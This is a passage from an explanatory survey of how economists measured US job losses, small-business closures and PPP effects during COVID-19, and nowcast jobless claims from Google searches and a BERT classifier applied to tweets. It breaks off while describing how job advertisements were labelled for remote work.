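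Round-number wages cause a smaller problem. Many people earn exactly $14, and when the upper limit of the lowest wage group passes $14, they all enter that group at once. The team treated them as if their wages were spread evenly between $13.50 and $14.50, so with a limit of $13.75, a quarter of them count as low-wage.

The tracker team compared each sample with national statistics and labelled the part of the economy it covers, whereas Cajner and colleagues reweighted their data to match the economy. To limit the effect of clients joining or leaving the data, the team took small groups, such as low-paid restaurant staff in one county, and reduced the weight of any whose employment swung too far. A group that fell to 40% of its July 2020 level kept 80% of its weight, and a group that fell to zero dropped out. This rule cannot distinguish a lost client from a mass layoff, so it must also understate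 some real collapses in employment. Clients tend to switch payroll companies at the end of the year, and the team corrected for that by dividing the change in winter 2020–21 by the change in the previous winter.

The finished series matched official figures well. Its employment changes from January to July 2020 had a correlation with those in the CES of 0.97 across industries and 0.73 across states. Measured against the QCEW, its typical error in 2021 was 1.7 percentage points in the 50 largest commuting zones, which are areas where people both live and work, and 3.6 points across all zones. Errors of that size would hide an ordinary month's change. But official county data arrive about six months late, and no official source breaks jobs down by both county and wage.

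### From spending cuts in rich areas to lost low-wage jobs

Chetty and colleagues argue that the job losses began when well-off customers cut their spending out of caution. The card data do not include income, so the team estimated it from the median income of the cardholder's ZIP code. This seems to have worked, since a study of JPMorgan Chase customers, whose incomes the bank could observe, found the same eight-percentage-point gap between the spending cuts of rich and poor customers. Daily spending by the richest quarter of ZIP codes fell from $8.3 billion in February 2020 to $5.5 billion between 25 March and 14 April. These ZIP codes accounted for 41% of the total fall, and the poorest quarter for 12%.

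| Change in 2020 | Rich areas | Poor areas |
|---|---|---|
| Residents' card spending, February to early April | −34% | −23% |
| Small businesses' revenue, January to mid-April | −61% | −31% |
| Small-business staff laid off within two weeks | 30% | 15% |
| Low-wage jobs, January to July | −21.7% | −16.8% |

The spending row compares ZIP codes by income. The other rows compare the areas with the highest and lowest rents, because rent reflects both wealth and density.

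Fear of infection explains the spending cuts better than lost income does. Purchases that involve personal contact, such as restaurant meals and hotel stays, made up less than a third of spending in January but 57% of the fall in spending. Government orders seem to have had a limited effect. Colorado let shops reopen on 1 May 2020 and New Mexico waited until 16 May, yet spending in the two states followed almost the same path. Across five states that reopened early, spending rose only about 1.3 points compared with similar states that had not yet reopened.

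Employers in expensive areas then advertised fewer jobs that needed little education, while advertisements for highly educated staff fell by similar amounts everywhere. By 15 April, the number of jobs had fallen by 39% in the lowest wage group and 14% in the highest. In early 2020 the richest quarter of counties lost more jobs than the poorest quarter, whereas in the 2007–2010 recession the poorest quarter suffered 29% of the job losses and the richest 21%.

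Across counties, each extra $1,000 of monthly rent went with a 6.8-point larger fall in low-wage employment. Remote work could explain part of this, because expensive areas also contain many offices whose staff began working from home and stopped buying lunch nearby. Controlling for the density of high-wage workers reduced the difference to 4.3 points, so empty offices may account for about a third of the pattern. Differences between employers do not explain the rest, because even among workers at the same company, such as a restaurant chain, those at branches in expensive ZIP codes were less likely to have a job in April than those at branches in cheaper ones.

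As in the ADP data, low-wage employment recovered more slowly than high-wage employment, and the reason changed over time. In December 2021 job advertisements were about 20% above their January 2020 level in both expensive and cheap counties. Low-wage jobs were still down 23% in the most expensive counties, compared with 9% in the cheapest, where raises alone could explain most of the fall. Chetty and colleagues concluded that employers wanted staff again but that many people in the worst-hit places had stopped looking for low-wage work. They attributed about 3 percentage points of the national shortfall to the continuing risk of infection and less than 1 point to extended unemployment benefits. This argument is weaker than their account of the collapse. Employers may advertise more because vacancies are hard to fill, and the team had no direct evidence for the causes it suggested, such as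 people moving to smaller homes or losing skills.

### Telling a closed business from a lost client

Many of the restaurants and shops that lost customers have only a handful of staff, and businesses that small open and close frequently. Homebase, which sells software for scheduling shifts and clocking in, has unusually detailed data on them. About 100,000 US businesses use it, and it gives researchers free access to daily records of each employee's hours and pay. The weakness of the data is that many businesses start or stop using Homebase each year. Kurmann, Lalé and Ta (2022), in *Measuring Small Business Dynamics and Employment with Private-Sector Real-Time Data*, followed 38,193 businesses that used it in February 2019. Over the next year, before the pandemic, 35% of them stopped using it for good, far more than the share of businesses that fail in a year, and new users equal to 66%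 of the original number joined.

For example, suppose 100 cafés with 10 staff each use the software. One month later, 20 have disappeared from the data, 8 because they closed and 12 because they switched to a rival product. The other 80 have cut their combined staff from 800 to 760.

| How the researcher treats the 20 missing cafés | Calculation | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| All closed | 760 / 1,000 | −24% |
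| All ignored | 760 / 800 | −5% |
| 8 closed, 12 ignored | 760 / 880 | −14% |

The ADP researchers used the first rule in their main paper and the second in their April forerunner. Kurmann and colleagues used the third, which they write as

Eₜ = Eₜ₋₁ × Σᵢ wᵢ(Aᵢ,ₜ + Oᵢ,ₜ) / Σᵢ wᵢ(Aᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + Cᵢ,ₜ₋₁)

Here Eₜ is employment in week t, and wᵢ is the weight that makes group i (an industry, size and region) match official counts. A is employment at businesses active in both weeks, O is employment at businesses that have just opened or reopened, and C is last week's employment at businesses that have since closed. A café that left the data only because it changed software is excluded from both the numerator and the denominator, which amounts to assuming that its employment changed at the same rate as the others'.

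The formula is easy to apply once the researcher knows which cafés closed. Kurmann and colleagues worked that out in four steps.

1. A business that later reappears in Homebase counts as a temporary closure.
2. They look up the others on Google and count those with a "temporarily closed" or "permanently closed" tag as closures.
3. They check the rest on Facebook. A business that posted regularly while it used Homebase and then stopped counts as closed, and one that kept posting counts as a lost client.
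4. A business they cannot trace gets the average closure probability from step 3 for its industry and size. If 30% of the traceable cafés stopped posting, each untraceable café counts as 0.3 of a closure.

They similarly counted a business as newly opened if it began posting regularly on Facebook only after it joined Homebase.

Businesses that leave Homebase may still fail more or less often than similar businesses. Kurmann and colleagues therefore scaled their closure probabilities so that the 2019 closure rate in each group matched the official one, and kept that correction fixed through the pandemic. This assumes that departing clients differed from similar businesses in the same way in 2020 as in 2019. For openings, they let the correction vary with the number of new clients, since otherwise a successful sales drive by Homebase would look like a surge in business openings.

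Mobile-phone location data independently supported the distinction between businesses that had closed and those that had only stopped using Homebase. Visits dropped sharply at businesses classified as closed, while those classified as lost clients kept receiving about as many visitors as businesses still using Homebase.

They estimated that businesses with fewer than 50 staff in four service sectors, including retail and hospitality, lost 13.6 million jobs between mid-February and mid-April 2020, 45% of the total. These businesses regained 9.1 million jobs by the end of June. Temporary closures caused 70% of the initial loss, and 40% of businesses were shut in mid-April. A year into the pandemic, 17% were closed, only about two percentage points more than over the previous year.

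The job-loss estimate is hard to reconcile with the CES, which shows that businesses of all sizes in those sectors lost about 13.5 million jobs. Both figures could be right only if larger businesses had added staff during the shutdown. Part of the gap arises because Homebase records hours worked, so it leaves out staff sent home on full pay, whom the CES counts. The Homebase figure is best read as the number of people who stopped working. Over the full year to February 2021, the estimates matched the QCEW closely except in leisure and hospitality, where the official figure was almost 10% higher. Kurmann and colleagues attribute that difference to larger firms that had shrunk below 50 staff and so entered the official small-business count.

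Kurmann (2021), in *Comments on Measuring business exits during the pandemic*, told US statistical advisers that such estimates were possible in almost real time. Estimates made that quickly are less accurate, because the first step of the method needs later data and the Facebook check needs four weeks of posts. The journal version of the study, *Measuring small business dynamics and employment with private-sector real-time data* (Kurmann, Lalé and Ta, 2025), distinguishes the estimates available at the time from more accurate retrospective ones.

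### Judging the Paycheck Protection Program

The Paycheck Protection Program (PPP) was the largest US attempt to keep small-business staff on the payroll. It lent firms up to ten weeks of payroll costs and forgave the loans of those that spent enough of the money on wages. Lenders approved the first loans on 3 April 2020, the money ran out on 16 April, and approvals resumed on 27 April. By August the government had backed about 5.2 million loans worth $525 billion, and it eventually forgave 96% of them.

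In most industries, only firms with up to 500 employees qualified for a loan. That limit allows a difference-in-differences comparison, since a firm with 450 staff and one with 550 probably faced similar conditions in 2020, but only the smaller could normally get a loan. Chetty and colleagues used the Paychex and Earnin data to compare firms with 100–499 employees to firms with 500–799. They left out food services, where large chains could often qualify too. They then calculated the cost per job.

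1. Employment at eligible firms was 2.48 percentage points higher, relative to the larger firms, than before the programme.
2. Some firms that they had classified as too large had in fact received loans, which shrinks the measured gap. They multiplied by 1.35 to correct for this and got 3.3 points.
3. They applied the effect to 53.6 million workers at eligible firms and got 1.61 million jobs.
4. They divided the $486 billion lent to those firms by the number of jobs, which gives $301,863 per job.

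The third step rounds 3.3% to 3%. Without that rounding, the estimate is that the programme saved about 1.77 million jobs at roughly $275,000 each. The rounding matters much less than the margin of error. The 2.48-point estimate has a standard error of 2.71, so the 95% range runs from about −3 to +8 points. At the top of that range, each job cost $86,201, and at the bottom, the loans saved no jobs. The abstract on Chetty and colleagues' project page still has an older result, a 2% effect at $377,000 per job.

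Autor, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of the Paycheck Protection Program Using Administrative Payroll Microdata*, made the same comparison with ADP's records. They followed firms week by week and compared those in the same industry and state. Before April 2020, employment had moved in parallel on both sides of the limit. It then rose at eligible firms relative to ineligible ones. In mid-May the gap was 2% among firms within 250 employees of the limit and 5% among those within 50. The narrower comparison is fairer but uses fewer firms, so its result is less precise. By December the estimates ranged from 0% to 3%, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero.

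Some industries had a higher size limit, so firms just below and just above 500 employees were both eligible for the loans. The researchers looked for a gap between these two groups, which would have suggested that something other than the loans explained it, and found none.

Autor and colleagues counted every firm that disappeared from ADP's data as closed. The same rule makes Homebase totals misleading, but it causes little error here if firms on both sides of the limit change payroll companies equally often, because the false closures then cancel out in the comparison.

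### Why the estimates differ

Autor and colleagues put the cost at $258,000 for each job kept for a year, while the $301,863 estimate from Chetty and colleagues covers a job kept for only five months. Dalton (2022), in *Putting the Paycheck Protection Program into Perspective*, matched more than 3 million loans to official wage records and reported a monthly cost. The estimates are easier to compare on a yearly basis.

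| Estimate | As published | Per job kept for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chetty and colleagues, to August 2020 | $301,863 for five months | about $725,000 |
| Autor and colleagues, to December 2020 | $317,000 a year | $317,000 |
| Autor and colleagues, to June 2021 | $258,000 a year | $258,000 |
| Autor and colleagues, larger effect at small firms | $169,000 a year | $169,000 |
| Dalton, 15 months after approval | $12,000–19,000 a month | $144,000–228,000 |

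Much of the difference between the estimates comes from how long each study counts the benefits. The government paid for the loans at the start, so each further month of saved jobs lowers the estimated cost of saving a job for a year. Chetty and colleagues stopped counting in mid-August, when they saw the two groups of firms converge. Autor and colleagues had data to December and assumed that the effect then fell linearly to zero by June 2021. That assumption lowers their estimate by $59,000, although the effect was already too small to measure reliably by December.

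The studies also adjust differently for who received loans. Autor and colleagues estimated that loans went to firms employing 81% of workers just below the limit and 27% of those above it, since some large firms qualified on revenue or profit. Dividing the measured gap by this 54-point difference multiplies it by 1.85, and they used 2 after trying several size ranges. Chetty and colleagues used a factor of 1.35, based on loan dollars per worker. Doubling their 2.48 points instead would have given about 2.7 million saved jobs at a cost of $183,000 each for the five months.

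The choice of firms may matter most. A comparison around 500 employees measures the effect on fairly large firms, yet firms with at least 250 staff received only 14% of the money lent in 2020. Tiny firms usually have less cash and fewer ways to borrow. *The Impact of the Paycheck Protection Program on (Really) Small Businesses* (2022) used data from a payroll company whose typical client has five employees and found that firms that applied for a loan raised employment by 7.5% over five months compared with similar firms that did not apply. Dalton also found the largest effects at the smallest employers. However, owners who expected to stay open had more reason to apply, which could exaggerate the estimated benefit.

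Kurmann and colleagues avoided that problem by using the days when the money had run out. They compared counties where more loans were delayed with counties where fewer were. In 2022, they estimated that small-business employment would have been about 10% higher in mid-July 2020 without the delays, a large effect for a funding gap of less than two weeks. Their explanation is that the money ran out just as many owners were deciding whether to close for good. In the 2025 version, they found that delays caused more closures but barely changed staffing at businesses that stayed open, which supports this explanation.

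Autor and colleagues found no effect on whether firms near the size limit stayed open. The two results are compatible if the loans worked mainly by preventing closures, which are much rarer among firms with hundreds of staff. In that case, a study of firms near the limit would miss most of the benefit. Autor and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that the effect was twice as large at small firms, which lowered their estimate to $169,000 per job per year. This is probably closer to the truth than $258,000, but it is still more than three times the median full-time salary, largely because most of the money went to firms that would have kept their staff anyway.

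## Predicting jobless claims before the official release

Unlike payroll records, which are private and reach researchers a week or more after payday, jobless claims are public and appear every Thursday. In March 2020 even that was too slow. In its statement *On Today's Initial Unemployment Insurance Claims Report*, the National Employment Law Project, a workers' advocacy group, mentioned reports that a surge of applications had jammed states' filing systems in the week of 16 March. The Department of Labor did not publish that week's total until 26 March. Several groups of economists tried to estimate weekly claims sooner from what people do online after losing a job, such as searching for how to claim benefits or posting about the loss on Twitter (now X).

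### The forecasting calendar

A claims week ends at midnight on Saturday, and the Department of Labor publishes national and state totals at 8:30 a.m. the following Thursday. Forecasters get information in a fixed order, shown here for the week ending 21 March 2020.

| Date | What became known |
|---|---|
| Thursday 12 March | Official claims for the week ending 7 March |
| Thursday 19 March | Official claims for the week ending 14 March |
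| Friday 20 March | Median forecast of about 50 economists for the week ending 21 March |
| Saturday 21 March | The claims week ended |
| Thursday 26 March | Official claims for the week ending 21 March |

The main studies predict claims before seasonal adjustment, which distorted the headline numbers that spring. Their target for the week ending 21 March is therefore 2.9 million, not the adjusted 3.3 million. The Department of Labor also revises each total a week later. Forecasters at the time had only the first version, so a fair test of a method has to use it too. Larson and Sinclair (2020), in *Nowcasting Unemployment Insurance Claims in the Time of COVID-19*, rebuilt the first versions from old press releases.

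The usual benchmark is an autoregression, which predicts a series from its own recent values. It is hard to beat in calm times because one week's claims are usually close to the previous week's. It fails when claims rise nearly twelvefold in a week, as they did in March 2020.

### Google searches

Google Trends is a free index of how often people search for a word or topic, as a share of all searches in a place. Its data lag by about a day and a half. In 2009, Google Research's *Predicting Initial Claims for Unemployment Benefits* reported that adding search data to a model based on past claims cut the average error of one-week-ahead forecasts by 15.74%.

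People also search for "unemployment" because they have read about it in the news, which weakens the link between searches and claims in ordinary years. In *Using the Eye of the Storm to Predict the Wave*, Aaronson, Brave and colleagues (2020) showed how much this matters by fitting a model based on Google searches to data from 2014–2019. It predicted 267,000 claims for the week ending 21 March 2020, less than a tenth of the actual number.

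Their alternative was to learn the link from hurricanes. People whose workplace has just flooded search for "unemployment" mainly because they need to file a claim. Aaronson and colleagues took the seven costliest hurricanes to hit the US mainland since 2004, picked the worst-affected state for each, and compared it with the whole country for six months before and after landfall:

ln(state claims / US claims) = α + β × ln(state searches / US searches)

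Here α gives each hurricane its own starting level, and β is the percentage change in claims that goes with a 1% change in searches. The estimate of β is 1.16, so when a state's searches double relative to the country's, its claims multiply by 2^1.16, or about 2.2. The estimate stayed between about 1.0 and 1.2 when any one hurricane was left out.

They then applied β to each state's searches in March 2020 and forecast 2.9 million claims for the week ending 21 March, which was correct to the nearest 100,000. The 95% interval ran from 1.0 to 4.6 million, so the accuracy was partly luck. For the following week they forecast 5.0 million, and the first official figure was 5.8 million. The abstract says both forecasts were made before the official releases, but the version that reports them is dated 16 April, after both releases. CROWE (2020), a research centre at the University of Wisconsin–Madison,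 made a search-based forecast before the first release. It expected claims to exceed 1.6 million, about half the actual total.

Larson and Sinclair tested search data more strictly. Each Thursday for ten weeks, from the week ending 14 March to the week ending 16 May, they forecast the current week's claims using only information available that morning, which included searches up to Monday. For the week ending 21 March, the forecasts from all of their models were 80–90% too low, including those that used search data. Aaronson and colleagues had searches for the whole week, and the later days matter a great deal in a week like that one.

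Larson and Sinclair's best model in the following weeks used the dates of state emergency declarations rather than search data. States declared COVID-19 emergencies on different dates, from Washington on 29 February to West Virginia on 16 March, and claims climbed after each declaration. The model expressed each state's claims as a multiple of their mid-February level and estimated the average multiple for each week after a declaration. It therefore used claims in the states that declared first to forecast claims in the rest.

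| Size of error for the week ending | Emergency-date model | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| 21 March | 80–90% | 80–90% |
| 28 March | 27% | 37% or more |
| 4 April | 4% | 22% or more |
| 25 April to 16 May | about 10–15% | about 1–6% for autoregressions |

In the peak week, ending 4 April, the emergency-date model missed by about 200,000 claims and the others by 1 to 3 million. Three weeks later, the plain autoregression was again more accurate. Forecasters in a crisis would benefit from running both kinds of model and comparing their errors from the previous week.

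Google Trends compares only five places at a time, so Larson and Sinclair included California in every batch and measured the other states relative to it. In *Now- and Backcasting Initial Claims with High-Dimensional Daily Internet Search-Volume Data*, Borup, Rapach and Schütte used daily volumes for a large set of search terms to produce a sequence of estimates for each week. The link between searches and claims seems to have outlasted the pandemic. The Chicago Fed's *Initial UI Claims and Google Trends in the Post-Pandemic Era* (2023) repeated the hurricane exercise for Florida after Hurricane Ian in September 2022 and found a β of about 1, within the earlier range.

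### Training a classifier to recognise job loss

Unlike search data, which are anonymous totals, Twitter posts include their wording and author. In *Using Social Media to Measure Labor Market Flows* (2014), Antenucci, Cafarella and colleagues counted tweets with phrases such as "lost my job". Their index predicted 15–20% of the variance in economists' errors in forecasting jobless claims.

In the most thorough later attempt, *Can social media reliably estimate unemployment?*, Lee, Tonneau and colleagues (2025) replaced the fixed phrases with a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to sort items into categories. They built it in four steps.

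1. They started from a random 10% of all tweets, kept users whose profile gave a US location, and collected everything those users and the people they mentioned had posted. They dropped retweets, as well as near-identical posts about holiday cash giveaways, which cause false spikes. This left about 15.7 billion tweets from 31.5 million users, almost a tenth of the US population.
2. Posts that announce a job loss are so rare that a random sample would contain hardly any. The researchers therefore sampled posts with job-related wording, such as "laid off" or "need" followed by "job", and paid crowdworkers to judge whether each author was unemployed. This gave them 4,506 labelled posts.
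3. They took Conversational BERT, a language model already trained on large amounts of social media text, and trained it further on the labelled posts.
4. They then used active learning, in which the current version of the model helps to choose the next posts for people to label. The aim is to spend the labelling budget on posts that will teach the model something, including wordings it hasn't met. Thirteen rounds added 4,332 posts, for a total of 8,838.

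JoblessBERT gives each post a score between 0 and 1. "I am unemployed" scores 0.99 and "My brother doesn't have a job" scores 0.23. A general comment about how many people are losing their jobs scores below 0.001, which matters because such comments multiply whenever layoffs are in the news. To decide which scores counted as job losses, Lee and colleagues used the cutoff that had produced the best claims forecasts over the previous year.

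### Precision and recall

The researchers compared JoblessBERT with a list of 75 phrases, such as "I just lost my job", on 3,546 posts. Precision is the share of flagged posts that announce unemployment, and recall is the share of all such posts that the method flags. The phrase list had a precision of 93.1% and a recall of 29.3%. With its cutoff set to give the same precision, JoblessBERT had a recall of 76.5%.

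| For every 1,000 posts that announce unemployment | Phrase list | JoblessBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Found | 293 | 765 |
| Missed | 707 | 235 |
| Other posts flagged by mistake | 22 | 57 |
| Precision | 293 / 315 = 93% | 765 / 822 = 93% |

JoblessBERT catches misspellings and slang, such as "needa job", that a list of phrases would probably miss. Researchers can also lower the cutoff to find more of the true posts, with some loss of precision. With the cutoff low enough for JoblessBERT to find more than 90% of the true posts, precision was still above 85%.

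A classifier's precision, the share of flagged posts that are really about job loss, depends heavily on the mix of posts in the test. Suppose a classifier finds 765 of every 1,000 job-loss posts and wrongly flags 5% of other posts. On a test set with 1,000 posts of each kind, its precision is 765 / (765 + 50), or 94%. On a real feed with 1,000 job-loss posts among a million others, it is 765 / (765 + 50,000), or 1.5%. Developers should therefore have people check a sample of the posts flagged in the full feed, rather than rely on a test set enriched with job-loss posts.

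Consistent errors do little harm if the goal is to follow changes over time. If a classifier always misses a quarter of job losses, its index is a quarter too low every week, and the forecasting model corrects for that. Higher recall helps mostly by increasing sample size and coverage. JoblessBERT identified almost 13 times as many unemployed users as the phrase list did. Their distribution across states was also closer to the official one, scoring 0.86 on a measure where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.38 for the phrase list.

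### Correcting for who uses Twitter

Lee and colleagues turned the flagged posts into a daily index, the share of active users who had disclosed in the past seven days that they were unemployed. A user who posted about being unemployed ten times in a week counted once.

Twitter's users are younger than the workforce, so the researchers reweighted the index, as the economists with ADP's records had done for firms. They divided users into 408 groups by age, sex and state and weighted each group's disclosure rate by its share of the labour force. Twitter does not record age or sex, so a second model estimated both from users' pictures and other profile details. Lee, Tonneau and colleagues report in *Supplementary Information for Can Social Media Reliably Estimate Unemployment?* that this model had scored about 91% for sex in earlier tests but only 52% for age, on a measure that combines precision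 and recall. For the third or so of users without a usable picture, the researchers drew an age and sex at random from the distribution among the other users.

Reweighting by age corrects less of the bias when the model misjudges users' ages. In a made-up sample, 2% of 700 young users and 1% of 300 older users disclose unemployment, so the raw index is 1.7%. If only a quarter of the labour force is young, the index should be 0.25 × 2% + 0.75 × 1% = 1.25%. If the model puts 30% of each group in the wrong age band, the apparent rates become 1.84% for the young band and 1.5% for the older one. The reweighted index is then 1.59%, so reweighting removes only a quarter of the bias.

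Reweighting still improved Lee and colleagues' forecasts a great deal, but only with the better classifier. The table shows how much each index reduced the average forecasting error, compared with a model that used only past claims and the economists' consensus forecast.

| Reduction in forecast error | Raw index | Reweighted index |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase list | 29.1% | 28.5% |
| JoblessBERT | 38.6% | 54.3% |

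The phrase list probably finds too few people to fill 408 groups, so reweighting adds enough noise to offset the bias it removes. Weighting also cannot correct for differences in how willing people are to post about losing a job. If men in their fifties seldom announce a layoff online, the few who do will be treated as representative of the rest.

### From the index to a forecast

The forecast comes from a linear regression. From the Friday of the claims week onward, when the economists' forecasts are out, it has the form

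claimsₜ = c + Σ θᵢ × indexᵢ + γ × consensusₜ + Σ βₖ × claimsₜ₋ₖ

The first sum covers the index for the past seven days, and the second covers official claims for recent weeks, usually about four. Before Friday the model leaves out the consensus, and before Thursday it also uses older official claims. Lee and colleagues fitted it on 208 weeks from 2016 to 2019 and tested it on the 156 weeks from 2020 to 2022, refitting it each week on the latest four years.

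The researchers fitted the regression to data from 2016–2019, but their article gives the tweet collection period as January 2020 to December 2022. The supplement dates the tweets from January 2009 onward, so the researchers could calculate the same index, with the same classifier, for 2016–2019. The regression used to forecast claims for March 2020 had been fitted only to earlier, much calmer weeks.

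The classifier, however, was built with hindsight. Its training posts came from any time before December 2020, and crowdworkers labelled them between January and July 2021. JoblessBERT was therefore trained on how people wrote about losing work in the pandemic, and nobody could have run it in March 2020. The phrase list did not use those labels. In the first week of the shock, it did somewhat worse than JoblessBERT but far better than the consensus, so most of the improvement over the consensus that week does not depend on hindsight.

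### The week ending 21 March 2020

| Forecast for the week ending 21 March | Friday 20 March | Wednesday 25 March |
|---|---|---|
| Past claims and economists' consensus | 327,200 | 327,200 |
| With the phrase list added | 2.32 million | 2.52 million |
| With JoblessBERT added | 2.66 million | 2.80 million |
| Official figure, published 26 March | 2.9 million | 2.9 million |

On the Friday, a day before the week ended, the model with JoblessBERT was 8% too low and the benchmark was 89% too low. This is the strongest evidence in the study, and the comparison is fair. The Wednesday comparison is less fair because the benchmark still contains economists' forecasts from the previous Friday morning, and some economists had revised their views by then. Aaronson and colleagues noted that private forecasts for the week ranged from 1 to 4 million. Anyone reading the news on 25 March knew that something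 enormous had happened, so 327,200 was no longer a suitable figure to compare with the prediction from the posts.

The average results depend heavily on the week when the benchmark missed by 2.57 million claims. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy by the root mean squared error, which squares each miss before averaging and so gives large misses the most influence. The 2.57 million miss alone is enough to produce an error of about 206,000 claims over all 156 weeks, nearly as many as Americans filed in a whole week in February 2020 (about 215,000). The model with JoblessBERT also beat the benchmark in 2021 and 2022, so the spring of 2020 doesn't account for all of the gain. It beat a stronger benchmark that included Google searches, too.

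The posts may be most useful below the national level, where no consensus forecast exists. Across states, the model with JoblessBERT was 36% more accurate than one that used only past claims, and 28% more accurate than one that used past claims and searches. City forecasts were less accurate, with a typical error of 0.73 standard deviations on the day before the release, compared with 0.45 for states. The researchers left ten cities whose official figures appear irregularly, including Austin and Hartford, out of the data used to fit the model, and errors there were about as large as in other cities. The model could therefore give rough estimates for cities without timely data.

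### When the claims themselves are wrong

Forecasts of jobless claims are only as useful as the claims themselves, which in 2020 were a poor guide to employment, sometimes understating job losses and sometimes overstating them. Early on, they were too low. *Labor Markets During the COVID-19 Crisis*, based on a large household survey, estimated that 20 million jobs had been lost by 6 April, but claims filed in the three weeks to 4 April totalled about 15 million. Some people had not yet got through to overloaded claims offices, and others never apply. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that many eligible workers don't know they qualify and that some employers discourage claims to keep their taxes down. In some years, by the Bureau of Labor Statistics' estimate, more than half of the unemployed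 never filed a claim.

By May the error had reversed, and even a perfect forecast of claims would have overstated job losses. Larson and Sinclair's weekly figures add up to about 35 million claims for the nine weeks to 16 May, far more than the 22.1 million jobs that employers had shed by April. A waiter who filed in March and returned to work in May is still counted in the total. *Reconciling Unemployment Claims with Job Losses* (Cajner, Figura and colleagues, 2020), a paper by Federal Reserve economists, also compared claims with payroll data. It concluded that the high number of claims had probably misled forecasters, who expected further job losses in May, when employment rose strongly.

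For the week ending 9 May 2020, a clerical error put Connecticut's claims at 298,680 in the national release, when the correct number was about 30,000. The error inflated the national total by around 11%, adding more claims than all Americans had filed in an ordinary week before the pandemic. An autoregression would have carried it into the next week's forecast. The JoblessBERT index showed no such jump, and Lee and colleagues suggest that it could have made officials more confident that the number was wrong. Larson and Sinclair sensibly used the corrected figure in their tests, but the tests therefore left out a problem that forecasters faced at the time.

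Fraud can have a similar effect. In early 2023, jobless claims rose slightly while Google searches for unemployment stayed flat, and the Chicago Fed noted reports that false applications in Massachusetts had inflated the national count. When two independent sources diverge like this, a sensible first step is to check whether a single state accounts for the gap.

Another response is to judge an online index by something other than claims. In *Measuring Job Loss during the Pandemic Recession in Real Time*, Aizenman, Brennan and colleagues (2023) built a daily job-loss indicator at the Federal Reserve, also by adapting an existing neural network to classify tweets. They found that it tracked job loss well during the pandemic recession, when claims were an imperfect signal. It also improved predictions of the official monthly flows into and out of unemployment, even in forecasts that already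 used claims data. For most purposes this is a better test than the one Lee and colleagues used, because few people care about claims for their own sake.

### Losing access to the posts

Since 2023, X has made its data much harder for researchers to obtain, so they can no longer run the Lee method in real time as designed. The classifier is public, but few people now have the posts to run it on. The platform's users have also changed since its new owner took over, so the old regression coefficients may no longer apply. The study period also included a run of well-publicised layoffs at technology companies, whose staff were probably more likely than most to announce them on Twitter.

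Lee and colleagues tested how well the forecast worked with less data. Discarding half of the users at random raised the forecast error by 44%, but keeping the half most likely to post about unemployment, judged by age, sex, state, number of friends and number of posts, raised it by only 13%. They also suggest moving to other platforms, such as Bluesky or YouTube. This would require a few years of past posts to refit the regression. Google searches are less informative than the posts were, but anyone can still download them.

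### Forecasting outside the training range

In early 2020 the record for weekly jobless claims, before seasonal adjustment, was just under 1 million. A model that had to predict 2.9 million had no similar past week to learn from, and some kinds of model cannot predict a number so far above the previous record.

Suppose a forecaster has four ordinary weeks of data on an online job-loss index, and in the fifth week the index jumps to 12.

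| Week | Index | Claims (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 210 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 230 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 290 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 310 |
| 5 | 12 | to be predicted |

A linear regression fits claims = 10 + 200 × index and predicts 2,410 thousand claims for week 5. A regression tree sorts the weeks into groups, for example those with an index below 1.25 and those above, and predicts the average claims of each group. Week 5 is in the upper group, so the tree predicts 300 thousand. A random forest averages many trees, so neither method can forecast more than the highest value in the training data, 310 thousand.

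Lee and colleagues used a linear regression, which could extrapolate from an unprecedented volume of posts to an unprecedented forecast. Extrapolating that far is risky, however. *Can Machine Learning Catch the COVID-19 Recession?* (Goulet Coulombe, Marcellino and Stevanović, 2021) compared linear and machine-learning forecasts of the UK economy, using 112 monthly indicators. Furlough kept British employment fairly steady in 2020 while hours worked collapsed. Linear models with many indicators wrongly predicted a collapse in employment, and the best linear forecast was no change. Ordinary random forests did well on unemployment, and on employment two or three months ahead. They can't predict values outside the range of their training data, but that limit did no harm in these cases.

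For hours worked, only macroeconomic random forests beat a simple autoregression one month ahead. These models sort the months into groups as a decision tree does, but fit a small linear regression within each group, so they can forecast values outside the range of the training data. Their mean squared error was 22–31% lower than the autoregression's, while the other nonlinear models did 5–50% worse than the autoregression and the linear models did worse still. The neural network could also extrapolate in principle, but its forecasts barely reacted to the shock. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues caution that the test covers less than a year of data.

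Models with many indicators wrongly predicted that housing costs, as measured in the UK's retail price index, would plunge. In the worst cases their mean squared error was more than ten times the benchmark's. The training data began in 1998 and contained only one recession, that of 2008–09, when output and housing costs fell together. The models could not learn from these data that this pattern was peculiar to a financial crisis, though an economist could have supplied that knowledge.

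The best remedy is to train on data that already contain a shock of the right size. Aaronson and colleagues used hurricanes, after which a state's claims sometimes rose about twentyfold, so the national surge in March 2020 was within the range of their model's training data. Larson and Sinclair used the states that declared emergencies first. Both methods assume that the earlier shock and the new one lead to claims in the same way. If the US had paid employers to keep idle staff, as Britain did, many people might still have searched and posted about losing work, and these models would have predicted millions more claims than people filed.

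## Using language models to read job advertisements

Job advertisements show what employers want next, whereas searches and social media posts come from people who have lost work. Hansen, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Work Across Jobs, Companies and Space*, trained a language model to read nearly 600 million advertisements from the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, posted between January 2014 and June 2026. The advertisements came from Lightcast (formerly Burning Glass), which collects them from more than 50,000 websites. The researchers classified each advertisement by whether a new employee could work remotely at least one day a week, so they counted hybrid and fully remote jobs together.

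### From advertisement to label

The typical advertisement has 347 words, most of them unrelated to where the job is done. The researchers dealt with this in six steps.

1. They cut each advertisement into passages of about 45 words. The job title was one passage, and each bullet point or form field was another. This gave 3.4 billion passages. People make more mistakes when they label whole advertisements, and a small model learns better from short texts.
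2. They chose 10,000 passages to label. A random sample would have contained few offers of remote work, so they took a quarter from passages with phrases such as "telework", a quarter from passages with looser words such as "home" or "location", and a quarter from passages likely to confuse a model, such as those that mention a nursing home. They drew the last quarter at random from the rest.
3. Three people labelled each passage. The researchers recruited them on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and turned away anyone who made more than one mistake on a 20-passage test. All three readers agreed on 92% of the passages.
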